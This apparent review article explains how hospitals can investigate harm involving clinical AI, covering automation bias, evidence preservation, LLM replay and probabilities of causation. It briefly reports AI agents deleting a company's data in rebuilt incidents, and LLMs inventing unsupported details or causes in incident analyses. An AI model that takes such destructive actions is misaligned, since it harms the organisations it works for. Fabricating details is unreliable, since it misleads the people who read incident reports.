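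Fatigue probably makes clinicians worse at checking notes drafted by an AI scribe. Most drafts are right, so checking means watching for rare errors, which people do less well when they are tired, interrupted or overloaded. A doctor is unlikely to check the thirtieth draft of the day as carefully as the first. The London practice's explanation, that a distracted member of staff filed the uncorrected summary, fits this pattern. But researchers have mostly studied diagnosis, and an investigator cannot apply an error rate from mammography to a clinic letter.

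### How far the results carry over to practice

Experimenters make AI errors common so that they can study them. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong advice on 30% of their test mammograms, and the Pakistani trial gave it on half of its altered cases. Tools in real use give wrong advice far less often. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from English screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers, or 9.33 per 1,000 women, while the first human reader detected 43.7%.

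From these figures, about 17 women in 1,000 had cancer by the end of the follow-up, and the AI missed about eight of them. A radiologist using it would encounter a cancer it missed in roughly one in 125 mammograms, and some of those cancers would have been too small for anyone to see. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the proportion of mammograms with a cancer the AI missed was almost one in four.

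It is hard to say which way this difference biases the results. Participants who notice several bad suggestions in an afternoon may become suspicious, so the experiments may underestimate how readily clinicians accept a rare error from a tool that is usually right. But participants also know that no patient will suffer, so they may take less care than at work. In addition, the older mammography study used a simulated AI, whose wrong suggestions may not resemble a real tool's mistakes.

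Evidence from real care is more reassuring, at least on average. In Sweden's MASAI trial, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, so women in the AI group were no more likely to have a cancer that screening had missed. Any automation bias in the trial was therefore too small to cancel out the AI's benefit, though it could still have harmed individual women.

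*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. The researchers did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This suggests that doctors were not adopting its output wholesale. It is weaker evidence about what they did in the few cases where the chatbot was wrong, because a comparison of all the notes could easily miss those.

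An older technology gives reason for some caution about averages. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American hospitals adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms on a large scale. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Pesapane blames how hospitals evaluated and used the software as much as the software itself.

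### What an investigator can infer

The experiments give an investigator a rough estimate of how often clinicians err when AI advice is wrong. How to interpret that base rate depends on what the researchers compared.

| Experiment | Result with wrong advice | Result for comparison | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% of mammograms rated correctly | 79.7% | Correct advice |
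| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | 45.5% of mammograms rated correctly | 82.3% | Correct advice |
| Taib and colleagues | 39% of cancers detected | 71% | No AI |
| Qazi and colleagues | 73.3% reasoning score, with errors in half of the cases | 84.9% | Unaltered advice |
| *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* | 40.0% of diagnoses correct | 62.5% | Correct advice |
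| Cusacovich and colleagues | 55.8% gave the AI's wrong diagnosis | 38.8% | AI's advice hidden |

The comparisons with no advice or hidden advice are the most relevant to an investigation, because investigators usually need to know what the clinician would have done without the tool. These comparisons suggest that the advice does influence clinicians, but less than the well-known mammography figures suggest. An investigator can use the rates from these comparisons to estimate whether the advice caused an error, but only with assumptions about how closely the experiment matches the case.

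The research links time pressure and slow ways of checking a tool's advice to greater reliance on the tool, so an investigator of the invented case could reasonably list the double workload and the slow archive as contributory factors.

Agreeing with a wrong AI suggestion doesn't prove that the radiologist deferred to the tool, though some researchers treat it as proof. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with breast-imaging residents, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. That may be acceptable for comparing groups, but in individual cases it would wrongly attribute to automation bias some mistakes that clinicians would have made unaided. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers missed about 29% of the same cancers without any AI.

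The radiologist's own account has limits too. Pesapane observes that doctors cannot feel automation bias the way they feel tiredness, so a radiologist who sincerely says "I made up my own mind" or "I must have trusted the software" could be wrong in either case. Clinicians also vary in how they respond to wrong advice. The 2026 pilot study with nurses cites earlier work by Gaube and colleagues, in which substantial subgroups of doctors repeatedly followed incorrect advice. An average across 27 radiologists is therefore weak evidence of how this one responds. How often this radiologist disagreed with the tool in the months before the mammogram would be better evidence, if the hospital kept a record.

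## Reconstructing what the AI showed and what the clinician did

Records of how a clinician used a tool are usually spread across several systems, and some disappear before anyone suspects an incident. Johnston and colleagues want investigators to identify the system as the clinician experienced it and to establish how its output entered into the decision. For the mammogram, that means finding out what appeared on the screen and when, and what the radiologist did next.

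### Preserving the evidence

Investigators of computer crime first collect whatever will vanish soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this rule to AI and places the exact material the model received near the top of the list. For an LLM, this includes the clinician's question, any instructions the software added and any documents it retrieved. Unless the software saves this material, it usually disappears once the model has answered. Logs last longer, if someone has switched logging on. Staff keep editing the guidelines that an LLM assistant uses, so investigators should copy them on the first day. The model itself changes least, but usually only the manufacturer has it.

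Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, apply European law to an AI tool for prostate scans. If a cancer is missed, they advise radiology teams to keep the scans, the AI's outputs and its heatmaps (coloured overlays that mark suspicious areas), and to avoid local fixes during the investigation. A hospital may not want a suspect tool to continue reading other patients' scans. Switching it off would protect those patients and preserve the evidence, whereas changing its settings or installing an update could overwrite what investigators need to examine.

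In the invented case, the hospital learns of the problem too late to follow all of this advice. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. A hospital that deleted its logs at six months would have lost them eight months before doctors found the cancer. Investigators could still look for the tool's result in the image archive or backups, or ask the manufacturer for it. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a court may more readily infer fault when someone had a duty to keep records and did not. A learning review should record the gap as a finding and continue with the evidence that remains.

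### Establishing the version and settings

A version number does not fully describe what was running. Suppose the mammogram tool scores each image from 0 to 100 and displays "benign" below a threshold that the hospital chooses. With the threshold at 20, the tool labels an image that scores 24 "suspicious". If the hospital raises the threshold to 30 to reduce false alarms, the same version labels the same image "benign". With an LLM assistant, investigators also need the system prompt, the standing instructions that the vendor or hospital adds to every question.

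Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that investigators often cannot verify which model version produced an output. They propose "model version attestation", a time-stamped and verifiable link between an output and the version and settings that produced it. Until tools provide this, an investigator can compare independent records. In the mammogram case, the IT department's record would give the installation date, and the stored result might carry a version number. If the two disagree, the hospital may have run the tool on two servers and updated only one.

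### Recovering the inputs and outputs

The software may not have received the same information as the clinician. A standard mammogram has four views. If one failed to transfer, the tool's "benign" label would be based on three images, while the radiologist had all four. A sepsis score depends on the test results in the record when it was calculated, so investigators should recover the original values, not later corrections. For an AI scribe, the input is the audio of the consultation, if a recording was kept.

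Investigators need both the model's original output and what the clinician saw. If the screen showed only the word "benign", a score of 19, just below the threshold for "suspicious", would look the same as a score of 2. The radiologist could not have known that the first result was nearly "suspicious", though the screen could have been designed to show the scores.

### Establishing what was on the screen, and when

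The log may contain "benign" even if the radiologist never saw the word. Investigators can open the case on a test system running the same software version with the radiologist's display settings, and photograph the screen. If they watch a colleague read a few cases, they may also find that people close the result panel or move it to a second monitor.

Missing alerts need the same care. If a pharmacist saw no drug-interaction warning, the software may have found no interaction, or it may have put the warning on a page the pharmacist had no reason to open. The first possibility concerns the model or its rules and the second concerns the screen design, but the pharmacist would describe both the same way.

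*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a narrative review, lists the alerts displayed, the user's actions and any overrides among the facts people may need after an incident. It also recommends logs with synchronised clocks. Hospital systems often come from different suppliers, and a one-minute difference between their clocks can reverse the apparent order of two events.

### Recovering the clinician's reasoning

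The radiologist's report is the best place to begin, because the radiologist wrote it without knowing the outcome. It may be short or follow a template, so investigators will also need an interview. The interview has limits, because experiments support Pesapane's point that doctors cannot feel automation bias. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for simulated patients, sometimes with AI advice and an explanation of it. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions. Outside medicine, *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way.

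"Did the AI influence you?" is therefore a weak question. The radiologist is a better witness to other things, such as:

- the order in which they normally look at the images and the tool's result
- what they knew about the new version
- mistakes they had seen the tool make
- why they tended to leave the earlier mammogram unopened on busy days
- interruptions and other pressures during that session

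After 14 months and thousands of images, the radiologist will probably describe their usual routine rather than this particular case. Investigators can check that description against records of other cases from the same day. It also makes sense to hear the radiologist's account before showing them the logs, since people tend to fit their memories to a document in front of them.

Investigators reviewing a missed cancer already know where it was, and this hindsight can bias how they judge earlier decisions. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI decisions, sets rules to limit the same bias in an AI judge that knows the final diagnosis. The judge must assess each decision on the evidence available at that point, accept any clinically defensible alternative, and not penalise a missed diagnosis that the evidence did not yet support. It may rate potential harm as moderate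 or severe only if there was a credible consequence for that patient. Human reviewers could adopt the same rules.

### Building one timeline

Investigators can now combine the records and the interview into a timeline. The table shows part of one for the invented case, assuming the hospital kept its logs.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before | The hospital installs the new version, and the manufacturer's warning reaches the IT department. | IT installation record; email |
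| 09:14 | The tool analyses four images and stores "benign". | Tool's log |
| 15:41:08 | The radiologist opens the case and "benign" appears. | Image viewer's log; test of the same display |
| Between opening and signing | The radiologist looks at the images. | Interview only |
| Same period | Nobody requests the earlier mammogram. | Archive log |
| 15:42:19 | The radiologist signs a "benign" report. | Reporting system |
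| 14 months later | Doctors diagnose the cancer. | Patient's record |

The radiologist had the case open for 71 seconds, which was too short to load the earlier mammogram. If the reporting system's clock ran a minute slow, the true figure would be 131 seconds. Neither figure shows whether the radiologist searched the whole breast or stopped at the word "benign". Comparing the time with the radiologist's other cases would help explain the speed. If the radiologist spent about 70 seconds even on cases where they overruled the tool, workload would be a more likely explanation than deference.

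If the hospital had deleted the tool's log, the 09:14 entry would be missing. Investigators could still run the tool's new version on the images, but the timeline should label the result as an inference about what the radiologist saw.

### The AI Morbidity and Mortality review

Surgeons hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss bad outcomes without blame in order to change practice. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, adapt the format to errors and near misses involving clinical AI. Their review has five steps:

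1. **Event detection.** Staff reports, chart reviews, monitoring or audits bring an event to light.
2. **Standardised intake.** A clinician completes a short form.
3. **Evidence preservation.** The hospital saves the input, output, version, user's role, clinical and screen context, and any logs.
4. **Multidisciplinary review.** Clinical, informatics and safety specialists reconstruct and classify the event.
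5. **Corrective-action tracking.** The hospital gives each action an owner and a deadline, and follows it up.

The intake form has 12 fields that a clinician can complete without technical help, such as the tool's name, what the clinician entered, what the tool returned and what a safe answer would have been. Investigators complete ten more fields, which cover the tool's version and settings, the origin of the data, whether logs existed, and whether monitoring should have detected the event. They also compare the tool's approved use with its actual use, which would reveal, for example, that a doctor had consulted a consumer chatbot the hospital had never assessed.

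Mui and colleagues allow reviewers to complete a review without the investigator fields if they record the missing information as a limitation and possibly as a weakness in governance. This makes reviews feasible for small hospitals. It also means a review could classify a missed cancer without establishing which version of the AI had analyzed the image.

Reviewers use "tool-in-loop attribution" instead of attributing an event to either the AI or the clinician. They follow the event in order through the patient's situation, the AI's input and output, the screen display, the clinician's interpretation, the resulting action, detection and the hospital's response. At each stage, they check whether risk entered or passed through. They then classify the event on four axes.

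The main worked example involves methotrexate, a drug that people with rheumatoid arthritis normally take once a week. Daily doses can be fatal. A 54-year-old woman with the disease sees a new primary care doctor and asks for a refill. Records from her previous clinic list 10 mg of methotrexate but not how often she takes it, and her pill bottle says daily. The doctor gives these facts to an LLM, which recommends refilling the daily dose, with routine monitoring and blood tests in six weeks.

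| Axis | What it describes | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that exposed the weakness | Incomplete records and a bottle labelled "daily" |
| Mechanism | How the AI or its use produced the risk | The model deferred to the wrong label and missed a well-known hazard |
| Clinical pathway | How care was affected | An unsafe prescription recommendation, with severe harm possible if the doctor accepted it |
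| Corrective action | What the hospital will change | An automatic check of methotrexate frequency, verification of the patient's medicines, warnings, pharmacist review and monitoring of similar refills |

Investigators need the model's settings as well as the doctor's question. In this case, the system prompt told the model to name any missing information on which its recommendation depended, but the model did not mention the missing frequency. An investigator who saw only the question might propose adding that instruction, unaware that it had already failed. The automatic check is a stronger remedy because it does not rely on the model to detect the problem. However, none of the listed actions includes telling the pharmacy or the previous clinic about the label, so other patients could have the same wrong instructions.

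Two clinicians, Mui and Basu, tested the classification by applying its four axes to five cases, and they agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence of reliability because both raters helped develop the framework, and the classifications are free-text descriptions with no published rule for deciding when two descriptions match. All five cases were also written scenarios about prescribing, so no clinician read the advice on a real screen or acted on it. The test therefore could not show whether reviewers would agree about the clinician's role in an event, which is often the hardest part to establish. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the framework needs testing on future incidents in different institutions.

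The axes also compress a complicated event. In the mammogram case, the early display, the weaker version, the workload and the slow archive would all have to fit into two short entries. Investigators could use the London Protocol to find the contributory factors, then use the axes to help hospitals search for similar cases.

### Why different parties hold the evidence

In "What happens when 'AI kills a patient'?" (*Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, 2026), Macrae argues that explaining AI's part in harm requires examining the whole system around it. Macrae wants investigators to combine six kinds of evidence, which Johnston and colleagues list. The table applies them to the invented case.

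| Kind of evidence | Example | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | The mammograms, the report and the later biopsy | Hospital |
| Experiential | How the session felt to the radiologist, and what the woman noticed in the following months | Radiologist and patient |
| Management | The staff rota, and the decision to buy the tool | Department managers |
| Organisational | How the hospital passes on manufacturers' warnings | IT and governance teams |
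| Technical | Version history and test results for this type of cancer | Mainly the manufacturer |
| Regulatory | Approval documents and reports of similar incidents | Regulator |

Each party produces its evidence through its own work and has reasons to guard it. The hospital must protect the woman's privacy. The manufacturer's test data may contain other patients' images. The regulator sees reports from many hospitals but does not have her medical record. Experiential evidence may exist only in people's memories until someone asks for it.

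In *Systemic AI Safety* (2026), Macrae asks healthcare organisations, among other things, who will hold the data needed to understand AI risks and what agreements will guarantee access to it. A hospital that waits for an incident before settling these questions will be negotiating with a manufacturer that may already expect a lawsuit.

### Full, partial and outside-only access to the model

How much an investigator can conclude depends partly on how much of the AI system they can examine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access, which they call white-box, grey-box and black-box.

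Usually only the manufacturer has full (white-box) access, which includes the model's internal parameters, training data and development records. In the mammogram case, the manufacturer could run both versions on the woman's images, compare their internal workings, and check how many cancers of her type were in the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing an output to its origins in a large model are often approximate, so the results are indicators and not proof.

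A hospital that uses another company's tool generally has partial (grey-box) access. It can collect logs, settings, prompts and user actions, and rerun the parts of the system it controls. The mammogram investigators could establish that the tool had displayed "benign" and that the new version gave the same result, but they could not tell from these records why the model had missed the cancer.

An outside regulator may begin with black-box access, meaning it sees only the product's inputs, outputs and timing. It can test the product repeatedly and look for patterns, but if the manufacturer has since updated it, the regulator may be testing a different system from the one that contributed to the harm.

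Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with a hypothetical AI assistant that steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The manufacturer has high confidence that corrupted training data caused this behaviour. The firm has medium confidence in its reconstruction of how the advice reached clients. The regulator can show that the harmful pattern exists but has low confidence about its cause. A report on the incident should grade each claim this way. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose this method but have not tested it on a set of real investigations.

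These levels also show the limits of Johnston and colleagues' view that investigators need not examine every internal computation. Partial access is often enough to reconstruct what the radiologist experienced, but finding out why the tool was wrong and which other women are at risk may require the manufacturer's help. Since the manufacturer also has the most to lose, the hospital could ask it to run the test with an independent observer present.

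### Replaying a model whose answers vary

In a replay, investigators run the same version of the AI on the same inputs to see whether it gives the same output. AI models that read images usually give the same result each time, so one replay of the mammogram could be informative. If it returned "suspicious", the investigators would suspect that the version, settings or image files differed from the originals.

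A single replay reveals much less about an LLM, because its output can vary between runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that this can happen on a provider's shared computers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. It recommends recording every input that could change the result and reporting how often replays match the original, rather than assuming they will.

Suppose that a patient receives a dangerous dose and the doctor remembers an LLM assistant recommending it. Investigators ask the same question 100 times, and the dangerous dose never appears. If its true rate is *p*, the probability of 100 safe answers in a row is:

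(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

If the true rate of dangerous answers were 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs would be about 5%. A higher rate is therefore unlikely, because it would probably have produced at least one. The "rule of three" gives the same limit without that calculation. Under this rule, if there are no occurrences in *n* runs, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious formula, which gives upper limits of about 20% for 15 runs, 11% for 30 and 3.7% for 100.

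The dangerous answer may have appeared even if its rate is below 3%. If the true rate were 1%, investigators would still see 100 safe answers in a row about 37% of the time, and a hospital that put 10,000 such questions to the assistant would expect about 100 dangerous answers. Investigators are also more likely to encounter a rare bad answer than its rate suggests, because the harm it caused prompted the investigation. Safe replays are therefore poor evidence against the doctor's memory, and a saved copy of the original answer is better evidence than any number of replays.

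The limit also applies only if the investigators reproduced the version, settings and wording. If the dangerous dose appeared in 40 of 100 runs, the hospital would have an urgent reason to restrict the tool, but it still would not know for certain what this doctor had seen.

A replay is more useful with a control. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents involving AI agents, such as the deletion of a company's data. They ran current models on each reconstruction and on a copy without the suspected cause. The models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause and in at most 1% without it. An investigator of the methotrexate case could ask the model the question 100 times with the bottle labelled "daily" and 100 times with no frequency on the label. If the model recommended daily doses equally often in both sets, the label was probably not the trigger.

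In 2025, doctors tried to reproduce advice that a 60-year-old man said ChatGPT had given him, that bromide could replace chloride. He had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months, become paranoid, had hallucinations and spent weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, his doctors had no record of the conversation and could not tell whether he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. They asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, and its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning.

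The man was a patient acting alone, not a clinician, but the doctors faced the same problem as an outside investigator. Their test shows that ChatGPT could mention bromide in such an answer, but not what he had asked or whether the answer he received included a warning. FOX 10 Phoenix's *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning* reports that the doctors wrote they would "never be able to know with certainty" what output he had received.

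### Using an LLM as an investigator

Hospitals could also use AI to analyse incidents. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (2026), Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues gave four LLMs descriptions of 19 radiotherapy incidents from a public American collection and asked each model to carry out a root cause analysis and suggest actions. Two medical physicists, who didn't know which model had produced which result, assessed each one against the analysis published by a national expert panel.

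| Model | Listed causes that matched the experts' analysis | Listed causes that physicists judged correct | Cases with fabricated or unsupported information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 92% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 88% | 32% |
| Grok 3 | 61% | 82% | 29% |
| o3 | 66% | 77% | 61% |

Physicists judged some causes correct that were missing from the published analyses, because those analyses were not exhaustive. An LLM can therefore suggest causes that a panel left out. The fabrications were mostly minor, such as explanatory details that the description did not support, and rarely changed the suggested actions. But the researchers did not measure their severity, and a plausible invented detail in an incident report could mislead later readers.

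One model declined to analyze one case. The physicists confirmed that it was right, because the "incident" was a routine alert with no harm and no workflow failure. The other three models wrote explanations anyway. A hospital that ran every report through such a tool could receive causes for events in which nothing had gone wrong.

These results probably show the models at their best. Experts had selected and tidied the public reports, which may already have contained clues to the causes, and the models may have seen the reports in training. The physicists gave identical scores on the five-point scales only 43% to 51% of the time, though their scores were usually within a point of each other. All four models are at least a year old, so newer ones may do better.

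Better models would still depend on the evidence that people give them. If the report of the missed cancer does not mention the AI tool, an LLM working from it cannot discover that the screen showed "benign" first. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues consider human-led analysis irreplaceable because somebody has to inspect the workplace, review system logs and bring specialists together.

An AI investigator may also share weaknesses with the tool under investigation. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that models can overlook errors in the output of models from the same family, so a hospital should avoid having an LLM judge advice from a related model. Hindsight may bias the investigation too. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work by Matsuura and colleagues in which knowing the outcome shifted LLMs' comparisons of clinical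 timelines.

LLMs already help write incident reports. In *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, nursing supervisors described incidents aloud in early 2026, and an AI scribe drafted the reports and flagged missing information. A supervisor had to check and edit every draft before it entered the hospital's system.

The order of work matters as much in the analysis as it did for the radiologist. A team that reads an LLM's list of causes first may stop looking for others. It would do better to agree on its own list from the evidence, then ask the LLM what the team has missed and check each suggestion against the timeline.

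## Testing whether the AI's advice caused the error

The timeline can show that "benign" was on the screen when the radiologist signed the report, but not that it changed what the radiologist wrote. To judge that, investigators use the but-for test, also used in law, and ask whether the error would have happened without the suspected cause. If the radiologist would have reported "benign" anyway, the advice did not cause the missed cancer under this test.

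Whether the AI's advice caused the error depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the advice had been different. Nobody can observe this, because the radiologist can read a mammogram for the first time only once. Investigators have to estimate it, and they must first decide what to compare the advice with.

### What "without the AI" means

"Would the radiologist have missed the cancer without the AI?" can mean any of these:

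- Would they have missed it if the tool had displayed "suspicious"?
- Would they have missed it if the hospital had no such tool?
- Would another competent radiologist have missed it too, given the same "benign"?

Comparing the radiologist's decision with the one they would have made given correct advice isolates the effect of the tool's mistake. Comparing it with the one they would have made without advice tests the effect of the hospital's decision to use the tool, and comparing it with the one another radiologist would have made tests whether this individual made the difference.

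The answer can depend on whether the AI's advice is compared with correct advice or with no advice. Suppose the cancer was so faint that most radiologists would miss it unaided but would find it if the tool marked the spot. Correct advice would have prevented the error, so by that comparison the wrong advice caused it. But the woman fared no worse than she would have at a hospital without the tool. If investigators write only that "the AI contributed," a manager might switch off a tool that was helping.

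A hospital considering switching the tool off should also allow for the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi describe, since its radiologists may have become less skilled at working without it.

The comparison with another radiologist resembles a step in malpractice cases, where an expert witness compares the doctor with a competent one of similar specialisation and resources (Terranova, Cestonaro and colleagues, 2024, *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare*). A learning review can make the same comparison without ruling on liability. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists rated 54.5% of mammograms incorrectly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If more than half of experienced colleagues would make the same mistake, replacing this radiologist would have done little to protect the woman. The comparison is fair only if the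 colleagues work under the same conditions as this radiologist, with twice the usual list and an archive that takes minutes to load.

Investigators must also specify which error they are testing. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents followed the AI's wrong estimate and chose the wrong next step for the patient in 19.4% of the cases where they had categorised the breast image correctly. An investigator who tested only the reading of the image would have concluded that the AI's advice did not cause an error in those cases.

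### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, put the but-for test into numbers. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the error would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. If the suspected cause is wrong advice and the comparison is right advice, it is:

PN = P(no error if the advice had been right | the advice was wrong and the error occurred)

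Experiments cannot measure this directly, but they can measure how often errors occur with each kind of advice. Those two rates set a minimum:

PN ≥ 1 − P(error | right advice) ÷ P(error | wrong advice)

The very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues made errors on 17.7% of mammograms with right advice and 54.5% with wrong advice, so:

PN ≥ 1 − 0.177 ÷ 0.545 ≈ 0.68

Out of 1,000 readings, 545 would end in error with wrong advice and 177 with right advice. Right advice would therefore prevent at least 368 of the 545 errors, so the chance that it would have prevented a randomly chosen one is at least about 68%.

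The true figure could be higher because the 177 errors made with right advice may not all be among the 545 made with wrong advice. Some radiologists might distrust the tool so much that they make a mistake when its advice is right that they would not have made had it been wrong. In the extreme case, the two sets of errors don't overlap, and right advice would have prevented all 545. Without further assumptions, the probability therefore lies between 0.68 and 1.

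Tian and Pearl show that the minimum becomes the exact value under monotonicity, the assumption that right advice never causes an error that wrong advice would have avoided. The assumption is plausible for most radiologists, but it treats each reading as fixed in advance, when a radiologist might report the same image differently on another day.

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, allow for this randomness. They assume only that the suspected cause never makes the error less likely, whatever the hidden circumstances. The classical value then becomes the lower end of a range. For the same radiologists, their formula gives a probability between 0.68 and 0.91.

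Mammogram ratings run along a scale, which complicates the calculation. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends it to such outcomes and separates two questions: whether the result would have been different at all, and whether it would have been one particular alternative. The woman needed a rating high enough to lead to further tests. A slightly higher rating that was still too low for further tests would have counted as a different result but would not have helped her. The figures from Dratsch and colleagues do not separate these two cases.

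### What the mammogram estimate assumes

The estimated minimum of 0.68 assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were as hard to read as those with right ones, a condition called no confounding. Suppose instead that they were harder, and that radiologists would have misread 30% of them even with right advice. The minimum would then fall to 1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.545, or 0.45. It drops below one half once the error rate with right advice passes about 27%.

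In hospitals this problem is probably worse than in the experiment, where the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong. A real tool is likely to fail on faint or unusual cancers, which radiologists also find hard. A hospital that compares its radiologists' error rates when the tool was right and when it was wrong will then blame the advice for mistakes that happened because the image was hard to read.

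Confounding can also hide a cause. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug that patients take to relieve a symptom. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 who were not. The trial alone suggests that the drug was necessary for only about one in eight of the deaths among patients given it. The court also has data on patients who chose for themselves, in which two of the 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who did not.

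The trial implies that if nobody had taken the drug, about 28 of those 2,000 patients would have died. The deaths among non-users account for all 28, so the two users who died would have lived without it. Terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, which made it look safe.

Tian and Pearl's figures are hypothetical, but a similar problem arises when clinicians choose when to consult an AI. If doctors ask an LLM assistant only about puzzling cases, the error rate in those cases will be high even if the advice is good. A hospital needs both an experiment and its own records of ordinary use to separate the effect of the advice from doctors' reasons for seeking it.

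The estimate of 0.68 also compares wrong advice with right advice. The same formula gives minimums for other experiments, some of which compared wrong advice with none:

| Experiment | Compared with | Error rate with wrong advice | Error rate in comparison | Minimum PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | Right advice | 80.2% | 20.3% | 0.75 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | Right advice | 54.5% | 17.7% | 0.68 |
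| Taib and colleagues, cancers the AI missed | No AI | 61% | 29% | 0.52 |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers, false alarms | No AI | 76.7% | 36.7% | 0.52 |
| The same study, very experienced readers | No AI | 36.7% | 36.7% | 0 |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, wrong main suggestion | Advice hidden | 55.8% | 38.8% | 0.30 |

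The aneurysm study counted any rating above the lowest level of suspicion as an error. The minimums are lower when the comparison is with no advice, and small differences in the error rates can change them noticeably. If the ten readers in the study by Taib and colleagues had missed 31% of the cancers unaided instead of 29%, the minimum would have been just under one half.

The advice may have caused harm even if the minimum is low. The very experienced aneurysm readers made the same number of errors with and without the AI, but the AI may have caused some errors and prevented others. None of these experiments exactly matches the invented case. Taib and colleagues studied a tool that left a cancer unmarked, whereas the radiologist in the invented case saw the word "benign".

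All these figures describe groups, so 0.68 would be too high for a radiologist who regularly overruled the tool. The error may have required both the tool's advice and the radiologist's agreement with it, so 0.68 does not mean that the tool was 68% to blame and the radiologist 32%.

Tian and Pearl also define a measure that is useful for prevention, the probability of sufficiency. It is the probability that wrong advice would have produced an error in a case where the advice was right and the reading was correct. The same data give a minimum of (0.545 − 0.177) ÷ (1 − 0.177), or about 0.45. Under these assumptions, wrong advice would mislead very experienced radiologists in at least about 45% of the cases they read correctly with right advice. That is a strong reason to change the display, whatever caused the error in this case.

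### From the error to the harm

Missing a cancer does not always change the patient's outcome. Some cancers grow so slowly that a 14-month delay makes no difference, while others have already spread by the time of the mammogram. Investigators therefore also have to test whether the error caused the harm.

Assume that finding the cancer at the mammogram would have had a 0.5 chance of giving the woman a better outcome. An oncologist would estimate the real figure from the tumour's type, size and growth. If the two links are independent, the probability that the advice caused the harm is:

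0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34

The advice probably caused the error but probably not the harm. The independence assumption is that cancers missed because of the advice are as likely as other missed cancers to be ones where earlier treatment would have helped. This may not hold. Radiologists may notice large, dangerous cancers whatever the tool suggests, so the cancers they miss because of the advice might be less urgent. Without this assumption, if the probability that the advice caused the error is 0.68, the probability that it caused the harm could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.50.

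Better evidence about the radiologist could not reverse the conclusion about harm. The probability that the error caused the harm is 0.5, so the probability that the advice caused the harm would not exceed 0.5 even if the advice had certainly caused the error. Evidence about the tumour could reverse the conclusion. If the probability that the advice caused the error stays at 0.68, the probability that the error caused the harm would have to be above about 0.74 for the advice to be the probable cause of the harm.

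The calculation also depends on how investigators define the harm. Each harm needs its own estimate, because earlier detection might have had only a small chance of saving the woman's life but a large chance of sparing her chemotherapy.

### The legal standard and loss of chance

Civil courts generally ask whether something was more likely than not the cause of the harm, meaning a probability above 0.5. American courts have often applied this standard by asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk. Tian and Pearl point out that this rule is conservative. If there is no confounding and the risk more than doubles, the probability of necessity must exceed 0.5, but it can also exceed 0.5 when the risk rises by less. In the mammography experiment, wrong advice roughly tripled the rate of error.

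Under this standard, the advice in the invented case counts as a cause of the error (0.68) but not of the harm (0.34), so the woman would be unlikely to win full compensation. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, describe the weakness of this all-or-nothing rule. A claimant with a probability of 0.51 recovers everything, and one with 0.49 recovers nothing, although the evidence is almost the same.

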